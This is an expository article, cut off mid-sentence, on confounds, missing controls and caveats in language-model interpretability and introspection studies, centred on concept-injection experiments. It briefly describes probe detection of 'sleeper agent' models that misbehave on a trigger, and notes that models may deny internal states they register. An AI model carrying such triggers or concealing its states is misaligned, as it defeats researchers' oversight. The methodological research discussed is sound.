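# Stating limitations and missing controls in AI interpretability and self-report papers

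## Controls, confounds and caveats in studies of what happens inside AI models

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside an AI model, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the model's outputs. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on text rather than from a programmer's design, so even its developers cannot directly see how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by measuring and altering the network's internal numbers. In self-report studies, researchers instead prompt the model to describe its own states and then try to establish whether the description is right. In both kinds of study, something other than the proposed explanation can often produce the same result, so how much a reader should believe depends on which alternative explanations the researchers tested.

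### How researchers look inside a model

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. No single activation has an obvious meaning. One layer might compute two thousand activations for the word "cold" in "The soup was cold", and two thousand somewhat different ones for "cold" in a weather report.

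A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. To look for grammatical tense, they would record the activations for many sentences, label each sentence past or present, train the classifier on those labels and test it on new sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar method for detecting "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger such as the year 2024 appears in the prompt. Its developers averaged the activations for exchanges in which the model answers "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for "no", and scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. The scores separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive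 case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 50%.) That is enough for an alarm but not for a claim about how the model works, since a probe shows that information is present in the activations but does not show whether the model uses it.

A model's activations mix many things together, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that is found in a model only after extra training. This result does not establish that the newer model relies on the feature or that the older one lacked anything similar.

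Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. To steer refusal, researchers average the activations on prompts the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers, which gives a direction v. While the model runs, they replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and check whether the model refuses more often. If it does, the direction has a causal influence on refusing. Barez and colleagues warn that adding αv may change several features at once, or may cause refusals through a mechanism that has little to do with how the model ordinarily refuses.

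A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, processes or dispositions, such as "I am fairly sure of this answer", or a 7 when asked to rate its calm from 1 to 10. Researchers can collect self-reports without access to the network's internals.

### The sentence-length example

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model represents sentiment. The team takes 1,000 sentences from film reviews, half favourable and half hostile, and records the model's activations at one layer. In this collection, the hostile sentences happen to be longer. The team trains a probe on 800 of the sentences, finds that it labels 90% of the other 200 correctly, and reports that the model represents sentiment. But a rule that calls every sentence of more than fifteen words hostile also gets 90% right. Activations carry information about length as well, so the probe may have learned to detect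 length instead of sentiment.

Length is a **confound** because it varies together with the claimed cause and could produce the result by itself. A **control** is a comparison condition in which only one of the two explanations, the claimed one or the rival, would produce the result. The team could assemble a test set in which favourable and hostile sentences have the same lengths. A probe that detects sentiment should keep most of its accuracy there, while a probe that detects length should drop to about 50%. The team could also run the probe on neutral sentences, such as lines from a bus timetable, and check whether it classifies the long ones as hostile. Testing on more reviews with the same imbalance would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict 90% accuracy there.

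If the team knows about the length problem and does neither, the paper has an **unrun control**, a comparison that would test a known rival explanation but that the authors did not run. If the team does run the matched test and the probe scores 84%, length alone can no longer explain the result, though it may account for some of the original figure. But hostile sentences also contain words like "dull" and "waste", and the probe might be responding to these individual words even if the model has no representation of sentiment. This is a **residual confound**, a rival explanation that remains possible after all the controls the authors ran.

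The team also trained only one probe, on one model, with one random division of the sentences. A number called the seed determines that division, and another seed would give a different one. A finding that rests on one training run, one model, one prompt wording or one sample is a **single-run result**. A **caveat** is a statement anywhere in a paper that limits what a finding supports, such as an acknowledgement of one of these problems. Many papers collect their caveats in a separate **limitations section**. A caveat about length discloses the problem but does not correct it.

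*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines probes meant to detect whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers score these probes on 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are requests from real users, so the two groups differ throughout in style. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained, with no access to a model, separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone gave 0.595, not much better than guessing. In a second collection, of harmful and harmless requests, wording again gave 0.993 but length gave 0.799, so a confound that hardly matters in one data set may matter in another. Noël concludes that a high score on the first set is weak evidence that a probe detects anything deeper than wording, but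 not that the probes are worse than a word count, because the word classifier learned from the labels and the probes did not.

By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports both checks for its claim that activations encode how demanding a question is on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale used in education. Question length did not differ significantly between the levels (p = 0.053), and classifiers that saw only the text did not fully account for the probe's performance. A p-value so close to the customary 0.05 threshold is weak evidence that the lengths were balanced, but reporting it lets readers judge the control for themselves.

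### Why both kinds of paper are exposed

Interpretability researchers can seldom check their methods against a known answer, because outside small models built for the purpose, nobody knows independently what mechanism a network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that the standard analysis identified brain regions as responding to human emotion. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT. The model's weights were random, so it had learned nothing, but a simple probe for sentiment still scored above chance on 300 film-review sentences. The paper describes this as an easy case, because a standard statistical correction removes the effect. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than those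 in a random network.

When there is no known answer to check an explanation against, researchers tend to judge it by whether it looks plausible. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to mark the parts of a picture that decided a network's classification. A map that highlights a cat's ears is persuasive. But when other researchers reset the networks' weights, many of the methods produced nearly the same maps as before, and the maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they had anything to do with the decision.

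Intervening on the network helps but does not remove the difficulty, because large networks are redundant. Several pathways can each be sufficient for the same behaviour, so cutting one may change nothing, and two incompatible accounts of the mechanism can both pass the test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that authors rely on validation scores instead of addressing this problem. They report that an intervention had the expected effect but omit the assumptions under which that effect would single out their mechanism. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited had a section stating such assumptions, and five treated a validation score as causal support outright. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to make their case, and a single person coded them, so the audit shows that the practice exists at prominent venues but does not measure how common it is.

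Training data can cause false positives in self-report studies. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts, moods and doubts, so a model can produce a fluent account of an inner life by continuing text in a familiar way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same model can also play both a character that claims to be conscious and one that denies it. This difficulty is known as the gaming problem: the usual signs of a mental property are so common in the training text that they are no longer evidence of that property in a model. The book gives the example of anxiety questionnaires, on which distressing prompts raise models' scores and relaxing prompts partly lower them again. This pattern looks like a mood, but associations between distressing topics and anxious answers would produce the same scores.

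The accuracy of a report is also weak evidence of introspection. A model may correctly output that it is "a transformer-based language model" because its training included that sentence, a case that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to separate accurate reports from grounded ones. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a report as introspection only if it has a relevant causal connection to the state it describes. Some experimenters test for this connection by planting a state in the model's activations and asking the model about it. Others compare reports with probes, and *Don't Ask* (2026) found mixed results. Steering a model along an emotional direction shifted its numerical self-ratings as expected, so the ratings depended on something inside the model. But a rating was often more strongly associated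 with the probe for a different concept than with the probe for its own. The probes used for comparison may also be confounded, for example by sentence length.

### Four things that go by the name of limitations

Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, define limitations as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. Working with 30 researchers in and around machine learning, they developed exercises for writing about limitations. Before seeing the exercises, many participants equated a limitation with a lack of generality or robustness. The finished list has seven types of limitation, ranging from whether the data fit the problem to whether the method needs special hardware. All are worth reporting, but they differ greatly in what they imply about whether a finding is true, and for the papers discussed here four cases need to be distinguished.

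| Limitation | In the sentiment study | What it can do to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Film reviews only, in English, one model | Limits its reach; the result stands for the cases tested |
| Unrun control | No test on sentences of matched length | Can overturn it, and anyone with the data can find out |
| Confound that no available control removes | A favourable sentence also makes favourable words likely to come next, and the team can find no sentences that separate the two | Could overturn it, but nobody can settle the matter for now |
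| Uncertainty from few runs | One probe, one seed, 200 test sentences | Can overturn it if chance produced the effect; otherwise alters its size |

Narrow scope is an easy limitation to admit, because the result still holds within that scope. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees had evaluated a model only on Western music, and the result, whatever it was, remains true of Western music. But the claim has to be equally narrow. If the sentiment team claims in its title that language models in general represent sentiment, testing one model isn't enough to support that claim. A second model that behaved differently would make the title false, even though the original experiment would still be valid.

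A missing control is more serious than a narrow scope because the claim may be false even for the sentences the team used. Calling both "limitations" hides this difference. A paper can list "we studied only film reviews" next to "we did not match sentence lengths" in the same apologetic tone, but only the second gives a reason to doubt that the probe found sentiment at all.

When no control is available to separate two explanations, the honest way to report the result is to give both, for example that the model represents either sentiment or what is likely to come next. Introspective talk in training data is often a confound of this type. The obvious control would be a comparable model trained on text without such talk, but few researchers could afford to train one. Controls can become available as budgets and methods change, so a caveat that none is available can go out of date.

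Too few runs can sometimes get the direction of a result wrong, not just its exact size. Noël measured whether larger models score higher on the test-detection probe, using the same four models and test items but varying the wording of the prompts used for the probe. Three of the wordings gave correlations with model size of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 wordings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Someone who tried only one wording could have reported a trend in either direction in good faith. Four models are very few for a correlation, but when Noël repeated the test on two other model families, the correlations again ranged from negative to positive. Adding test items would not have exposed the problem, because the differences came from the prompt wording.

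### Feynman's rule and its price

The classic statement of what researchers should tell their readers is *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), the physicist Richard Feynman's address to graduating students at the California Institute of Technology. It describes Pacific islanders who had seen military aircraft land with supplies. Hoping the aircraft would return, they built runways, lit fires along them and put a man in a hut with wooden headphones. Feynman thought some research similarly copies the outward form of science but lacks a particular kind of honesty. He said an experimenter should report "everything that you think might make it invalid", including other causes that could explain the result, and describe the alternative explanations that earlier experiments eliminated, so that readers can check that they have been ruled out.

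Feynman's examples are mostly about controls. An advertisement boasted that a brand of cooking oil does not soak through food, but left out that no oil does at the right temperature. A physicist working with heavy hydrogen had to compare his results with someone else's data on light hydrogen, taken on different apparatus, because the laboratory would not give him accelerator time for an experiment that would not produce a new result. In 1937 an experimenter named Young tried to find out how rats in a corridor of identical doors kept recognising the one that had led to food. He repainted the doors, masked the smells and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell from the sound of the floor, until he laid the corridor in sand. According to Feynman, later experimenters kept running rats without the sand.

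The extra measurement that the rule requires takes time and equipment, as the hydrogen case shows, and it may overturn the result. Over half of the participants in the study by Smith and colleagues also raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that a paper could be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another kept to three or four per paper, partly to avoid conceding too much to reviewers. The participants were a small group of volunteers, and their fears are not evidence of how reviewers behave, but fear alone can be enough to make a researcher leave a limitation out. Feynman ended his address by wishing the students a post where they would not have to give up their integrity to keep their position or funding.

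One participant in the same study objected to the ideal itself, arguing that speculative warnings can do harm. The researcher's example was advice for pregnant women that lasted for decades before anyone tested it and found no risk. The objection is fair against listing every conceivable problem, but weaker against naming sentence length as a confound when a fifteen-word cut-off predicts the labels as well as the probe does.

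## Finding the rival explanations of a model's report about itself

To find the missing controls in a self-report study, an author first writes the claim as a sentence that could prove false. The author then lists the other processes that would make the model give the same answers and names a control for each. Studies of concept injection illustrate this, because since late 2025 several groups have proposed rival explanations to the same claim and run controls for some of them.

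In concept injection, an experimenter steers a model by adding a concept's vector to its activations, then asks the model whether it notices anything. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic introduced the experiment in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It has an advantage over an ordinary conversation with a model because the experimenter put the state there and so knows the right answer.

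### Lindsey's experiment

To make the vectors, Lindsey drew 50 words at random. For each one he prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the word, and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply began. From these he subtracted the average activations for other words:

v(word) = h(word) − average h(other words)

Whatever all such prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, cancels out, and what remains is specific to the word.

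In the test prompt, the questioner introduces themselves as an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on some trials. The questioner then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Lindsey added the vector starting at the line that opens the trial and continuing until the end of the model's reply. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, answer yes, name the right concept, and claim the detection before naming it.

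Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In one failed trial, after "ocean" was injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the replies became garbled.

Lindsey also ran **sham trials**, in which the model gets the same prompt as in a real intervention but the experimenter adds no vector. They test the simplest rival explanation, that the prompt alone leads the model to say yes. Anthropic's production models gave no false positives in 100 sham trials, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

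*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what a study without sham trials would miss. When concepts were injected into the base version of Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model, before it was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect them in about 40% of trials. It also claimed a detection in 42.3% of sham trials, so its answers contained no information about the injections.

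Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state.
- **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the network, and not by way of text that the model has already written and can read back.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The network registers something like "there is a thought about love" before reporting it. An impulse to produce the word "love", which happens to complete the sentence "I am thinking about", does not qualify.

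Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated the last of these directly, but he approached it through the wording of the question. An impulse to write "bread" would be enough for a model to answer "What are you thinking about?", but that impulse alone would not give it a reason to say yes when asked whether a thought had been injected.

The claim is that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes internally detects that someone has altered its activations, and reports this. Sham trials show that the reports depend on the injection, but not how the injection produces them.

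### Yes-bias

Injecting a vector disturbs the network, which might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. This yes-bias would look the same as detecting the vector. Sham trials, which inject no vector, cannot reveal it. The control is to inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. Lindsey did this with Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers.

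Victor Godet, a physicist at the French research organisation CNRS, argued in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025) that counting answers is too coarse a check. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If d is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and those are the only two candidates, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

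Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is −4 for the question about injected thoughts and −12 for a question with an obviously false premise. An injection that raises both by 5 takes the probability of a yes from 2% to 73% on the first question, and from almost zero to 0.09% on the second. The model now answers yes to the first question and no to the second, so the effect looks specific to introspection, even though the injection raised d by the same amount for both.

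Godet measured d directly in Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) and in smaller models, comparing "Do you detect an injected thought?" with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" As he increased the injection strength, d rose in much the same way for both questions, and it also followed the same pattern across layers. At one intermediate strength the model answered yes to the first question and no to the second, so counting answers would have missed the similar rise in d.

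The post is a small study whose plots use a single example vector, the difference between a greeting in capitals and the same greeting in normal type. Its one-line prompt omits Lindsey's explanation of the experiment. Godet states that the post has no bearing on larger models. A reader who repeated the comparison on two Gemma 2 models reported in the comments that the curves for the two questions separated for some concepts, such as "sandwich", but looked like a plain yes-bias for others.

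In December 2025 Godet tried a task in which the model had to locate the injection instead of answering yes or no. According to Macar and colleagues, the model still did better than chance. A push towards "yes" cannot explain that, because it does not favour one location over another. Godet later commented that he had been sceptical, had not expected the task to work in such small models, and had changed his mind "quite a bit". He suggested the models may be able to locate an injection but be unwilling to say that they detect one.

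Macar and colleagues tested yes-bias in another way. Suppose one direction in activation space makes the model answer yes, and a concept vector triggers a detection to the extent that it points that way. For any two concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A point in opposite directions, so at most one of them should trigger a detection. The team tested 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B often detects, and both vectors triggered a detection in 23.3% of the pairs. This is evidence against a single yes direction, but weaker evidence against Godet's version, in which any disturbance makes a confident "no" less confident, because A − B and B − A are both disturbances.

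Random vectors are a better control for Godet's version, since they disturb the network without representing anything. Godet saw similar effects with random vectors in his small models. In Opus 4.1, however, Lindsey had to make random vectors about four times as strong as his usual concept vectors before the model reported any, and even then it reported only 9 in 100. A general disturbance may therefore explain the whole effect in some small models, but it explains Claude's results poorly. Measuring logit differences on unrelated questions in Claude would test this more directly.

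### Reading its own output

A model steered towards the sea will write about the sea, and after a few sentences it could infer from its own text that something is wrong. That inference would violate internality. Lindsey's grading rule controls for this by failing any reply in which the concept appears before the claim of detection. One of the replies this rule excluded followed an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer. The model first denied detecting anything, then described its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", and then reversed its answer.

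The vector could also push the model to mention the concept, and claiming to detect it could be the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming to have detected it. Opus 4.1 still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues used a similar prompt, and another that penalised the model for mentioning any concept. Gemma3-27B and the larger Qwen3-235B still detected concepts at moderate rates, without false positives.

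These controls rule out rival explanations of the model's "yes" better than they rule out rival explanations of the concept it then names. In Lindsey's design, the vector is still active while the model writes its reply. Once the model has written "the injected thought is about", a vector for "bread" makes "bread" a likely next word whether or not the model has recognised anything.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the vector before asking the question. They worked with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and proceeded as follows:

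1. They wrote both sides of an opening exchange in advance, so that the model produced no text of its own under steering.
2. They added the vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed this exchange. A model stores intermediate results for earlier words, in what is known as the key-value cache, and consults them when it processes later ones.
3. They removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message.
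4. They supplied the first words of the reply, "The answer is", and read off the probability that the next word would be "yes".

When the prompt gave just a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The team then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a network like this one could access its earlier states. With these additions, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The model had written nothing under steering, so it had no steered output on which to base its answer.

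To test whether the model could name the injected concept, the team gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and asked for a number. A leftover tendency to produce the word "death" would not help the model choose the digit 4. They read the answers from a layer near the end of the network, where the signal was clearer than in the final output. Under the best of their 24 prompts, the model picked "programming" in 99.9% of the trials where it was injected, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Its answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17, which random noise would not produce. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the concept may simply have persisted in the cache, where the model could match it against the list without recognising it as an injection. They also note that naming worked best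 under prompts where detection was no better than chance.

Other results in the same study make yes-bias a possible explanation again. Injection shifted the probability of a yes by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, the shift on these harder questions was larger than on the question about injected thoughts. Godet's objection applies here because the results are measured as probabilities. Questions with obvious answers start close to 0% or 100%, where even a large push barely changes the probability. However, random noise of the same size as the concept vectors produced almost no shift towards yes.

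### Noticing something unusual

In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so a model that detected only that something was odd would score as well as one that detected an intervention. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding a third type of trial, the "gaslight" condition. They left the activations unaltered but began the prompt with repeated assertions that the model is obsessed with some concept, such as olives, and must mention it in every response. The usual description of the experiment followed.

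Singh and colleagues tested five open-weight models because outsiders cannot access Claude's internals. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false positives on sham trials and a fair number of detections. Singh and colleagues note that, taken at face value, Llama's detection rate would make it substantially better at introspection than Claude. But both models also reported injections on gaslight trials. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 48.5% of gaslight trials, 10.9% of injected trials, and none of the sham trials.

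The team then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one of the two prompt wordings, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the experimenters did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

On injected trials, the model chose each of the two types of interference almost equally often. Its answers contain some information, since it reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt, but it was far from reliably telling the two apart.

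The failure is weaker evidence than it first appears. The gaslight text is visible in the prompt, so a model can recognise it without introspection, yet Llama labelled it correctly only 27.7% of the time. Llama may simply be bad at using the three labels. The injection depth may also matter. Singh and colleagues injected at whichever tested layer gave the most accurate detection, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early is close to a change in the input words themselves, so it may be harder to distinguish from a manipulated prompt than a vector added two-thirds of the way through, as in Lindsey's study.

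Singh and colleagues conclude only that success with two options is not evidence that these models can introspect. They do not claim that the models cannot. They add that passing the three-option test would not prove introspection either. A simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own state.

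Lindsey had tested a related rival explanation, that injections make the model hallucinate text in its input. He injected a word's vector over an unrelated sentence, and the models could often both name the injected word and copy the sentence correctly. This shows that the injection had not overwritten the input, but not that the models could distinguish an injection from other causes of an unusual state.

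One result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues fits the simpler explanation. In some prompts, they falsely told the model that the researcher had fine-tuned its weights instead of altering its activations. The model detected the intervention about as well as it did with the true description, so the researchers infer that it cannot tell which kind of intervention was used. In the revised paper, they respond to Singh and colleagues by limiting their claim to "intervention reporting" and stating that they have not tested whether the model can tell an injection from a manipulated input.

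### Answers that are already in the prompt

Concept injection rules out by design the explanation that a model found the answer in its prompt, because the prompt is the same in injected and sham trials. To do better than chance, the model needs **privileged access**, meaning information about its own states that an outsider who sees only its inputs and outputs would lack. Studies without injection have to establish privileged access separately, and Singh and colleagues re-examined two that had not.

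In one study, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B a series of labelled sentences describing someone's actions, such as a parent telling a baby that they loved her or hated her, then had it predict the labels of new sentences. To create the labels from the model's own activations, the researchers trained a probe to detect ethical violations and sorted the sentences by how far their activations lay along the probe's direction. A model that predicts these labels seems to be reading its own activations, but it could do equally well by judging whether the person described had behaved badly.

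Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels at random before training the probe. This removed the link between the probe's direction in the activations and the meaning of the sentence, but a model with access to its activations could still, in principle, predict where a sentence fell along that direction. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. This shows that the original success did not require access to the activations, but it does not prove that the model has no access, because a shuffled direction may also be harder to learn from examples.

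Ji-An and colleagues also used labels that did not depend on ethics, based on the direction in which the activations vary most. As a control for these labels, Singh and colleagues trained an input-only probe on the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them. The probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. An observer who saw only the sentences could therefore have matched the model's apparent self-knowledge.

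The other study, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave a model prompts containing a false statement that conflicted with its knowledge, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's activations, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Singh and colleagues trained input-only probes on two words, such as "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that created the conflict. Guessing among the three classes would give an accuracy of about 0.33.

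| Label to predict | Model's own prediction | Input-only probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3-70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3-27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The probes had 450 training cases and the models only 30 examples in the prompt, so the table does not compare the two fairly. But it does show that the input contains enough information to predict the labels this well, which is what matters for privileged access. Singh and colleagues note that a different version of either study might still demonstrate privileged access.

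### Looking at the mechanism

Several of these rival explanations predict the same answers as the claim, so asking more questions of the same kind will not tell them apart from it, but examining how the network arrives at its answers might. Macar and colleagues tried this in Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts. Their paper bears on the same dispute as that of Singh and colleagues, but it is not a reply, since it appeared two months earlier, in March 2026.

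They found a group of features in later layers that push the answer towards "no". These "gate" features are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection suppresses them through hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", each of which responds weakly to disturbances in its own direction. When the gates were reset to their no-injection values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference. So in this model, an injection leads to a "yes" mainly by suppressing the features that produce "no" by default.

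This is good evidence that detection involves more than a concept vector happening to point towards "yes", but weaker evidence against a general loss of confidence. Many of the gates are associated with negative answers to questions in ordinary text, and if they also support the "no" to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", an injection should weaken that answer as well. Recording the same gates during unrelated questions would test this, but the paper's main text reports no such comparison. The mechanism also doesn't distinguish an intervention from an unusual state. Macar and colleagues describe it as anomaly detection, which is the rival explanation Singh and colleagues propose. Recording the gates during gaslight trials would show whether a manipulated prompt suppresses them too.

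Macar and colleagues also show that a failure to detect injections can have rival explanations. Assistant models learn in training to deny having thoughts, so a model might register an injection and still answer no. When they removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Changing the prompt can have as large an effect. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy on injected and sham trials, where chance is 50%. It was 55% with a plain prompt and between 79% and 94% when the prompt also contained a document, whatever the document was about. An author who reports that a model cannot detect injections therefore needs to show that the prompt gave it a reasonable chance to report them.

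The table lists each part of the claim, its rival explanation, and the state of the evidence. The last row has no control because researchers do not agree on what would show that a network represents its own state as a state.

| Claim | Rival | Control | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report depends on the injection | The prompt alone invites a yes | Sham trials | Yes. Lindsey found no false positives in 100 trials of Claude production models |
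| The "yes" is about the injection | Yes-bias | Unrelated questions, compared by logits; a task without yes or no | In part. Lindsey counted answers in Claude; Godet compared logits in small models and found a shared shift, but later found above-chance localization |
| The report comes from inside the network | The model reads its own output | Removing the vector before the question, with no text written under steering | Yes, by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues; detection persisted but depended heavily on the prompt |
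| The model claims a detection because it made one | The vector creates pressure to mention the concept | A prompt that lets the model mention any concept without claiming detection | Yes, by Lindsey and by Macar and colleagues; detection persisted |
| The model recognises which concept was injected | The vector makes the concept's name a likely next word | Removing the vector and asking for a number from a shuffled list | Yes, by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues; seven of nine concepts identified at least sometimes, though the concept may merely have persisted |
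| The model registers an intervention | It registers only that something is unusual | Gaslight trials with three possible answers | Yes, by Singh and colleagues in open-weight models, which failed; not in Claude |
| The model uses information that an outsider lacks | The answer can be predicted from the prompt | Input-only probes; shuffled labels | Yes, by Singh and colleagues for two studies without injection; the rival explained both results |
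| The network represents its own state as a state | A direct link from the disturbance to the answer | None agreed | No |

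## Finding the rival explanations of an interpretability result

The procedure for self-reports also works for claims about mechanisms, but the rival explanations are different. Some interpretability methods return a meaningful-looking result for almost any network, including one that has learned nothing. Others pick up information that was already in the input. When researchers alter part of a network to see what it does, the effect may come from the disturbance itself and have little to do with what that part normally does.

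### Saliency maps

A saliency map supports a claim such as "the network classified this picture as a cat because of the ears". Most methods use the gradient. For each pixel, they calculate how much the score for "cat" would change if the pixel changed slightly, and they highlight the pixels with the largest values. The rival explanation is that the map describes the picture and contains little information about the network.

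In a 2018 study, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reset a network's weights and found that many saliency maps stayed nearly the same. They also examined networks trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a cat might be labelled "bus". Such a network can memorise its examples but cannot learn that ears go with cats. Leavitt and Morcos report that many methods gave nearly identical maps in this condition too. They attribute this partly to the methods' mathematics, since gradients naturally emphasise edges.

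A method that fails these tests cannot support the claim about ears, and one that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels, because a map can depend on the weights without showing what determined the classification. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues had set stricter requirements in 2017. If two pictures differ in one feature and the network classifies them differently, the map should highlight that feature. It should not highlight a feature that doesn't affect the network's output. Two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same maps. Many methods did not meet these requirements.

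Another control tests whether people who see a network's saliency maps get better at predicting what it will do, as they should if the maps explain its decisions. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which the maps did not improve predictions and another in which they helped only a little. They also note that some of the researchers who exposed flaws in saliency methods designed more robust ones, but later studies found significant flaws in those too.

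### Probes and control tasks

Suppose a probe can predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations. The usual claim is that the model represents parts of speech. A rival explanation is that the probe learned them from its own training examples. If the activations only identify the word, a probe with enough examples can memorise that "table" is usually a noun.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to test for this. They gave every word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "table" might always be class 7 and "run" always class 31. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

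selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a simple linear probe gets 93% on parts of speech and 65% on the random labels, so its selectivity is 28 percentage points. A larger probe gets 95% and 91%, a selectivity of only 4 points. Because the larger probe can learn almost any labels, its higher accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the time were not selective when applied to ELMo, an early language model.

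High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe's memorisation explains the result. But the network may not have computed the property, since the input may already have contained it, and the network may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several later responses to these problems, including limiting the capacity of probes and amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

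### Networks with random weights

The dead salmon study of 2009 found apparent brain activity in a dead fish because its analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The standard analysis tests each of the many small volumes in a brain scan separately. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in twenty is significant by chance, so 10,000 tests on a dead fish would produce about 500 significant results. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005.

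*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) deliberately repeats this error with its random version of BERT. At each layer, it tests every main direction of variation in the activations for a correlation with sentiment. Without the correction, several directions come out significant.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help when the effect is real but the network did not have to learn anything to produce it. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "dull" tends to appear in hostile reviews. Comparing the probe with guessing cannot reveal this. The paper therefore compares it with probes on randomised networks. The researcher resets the weights B times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and calculates

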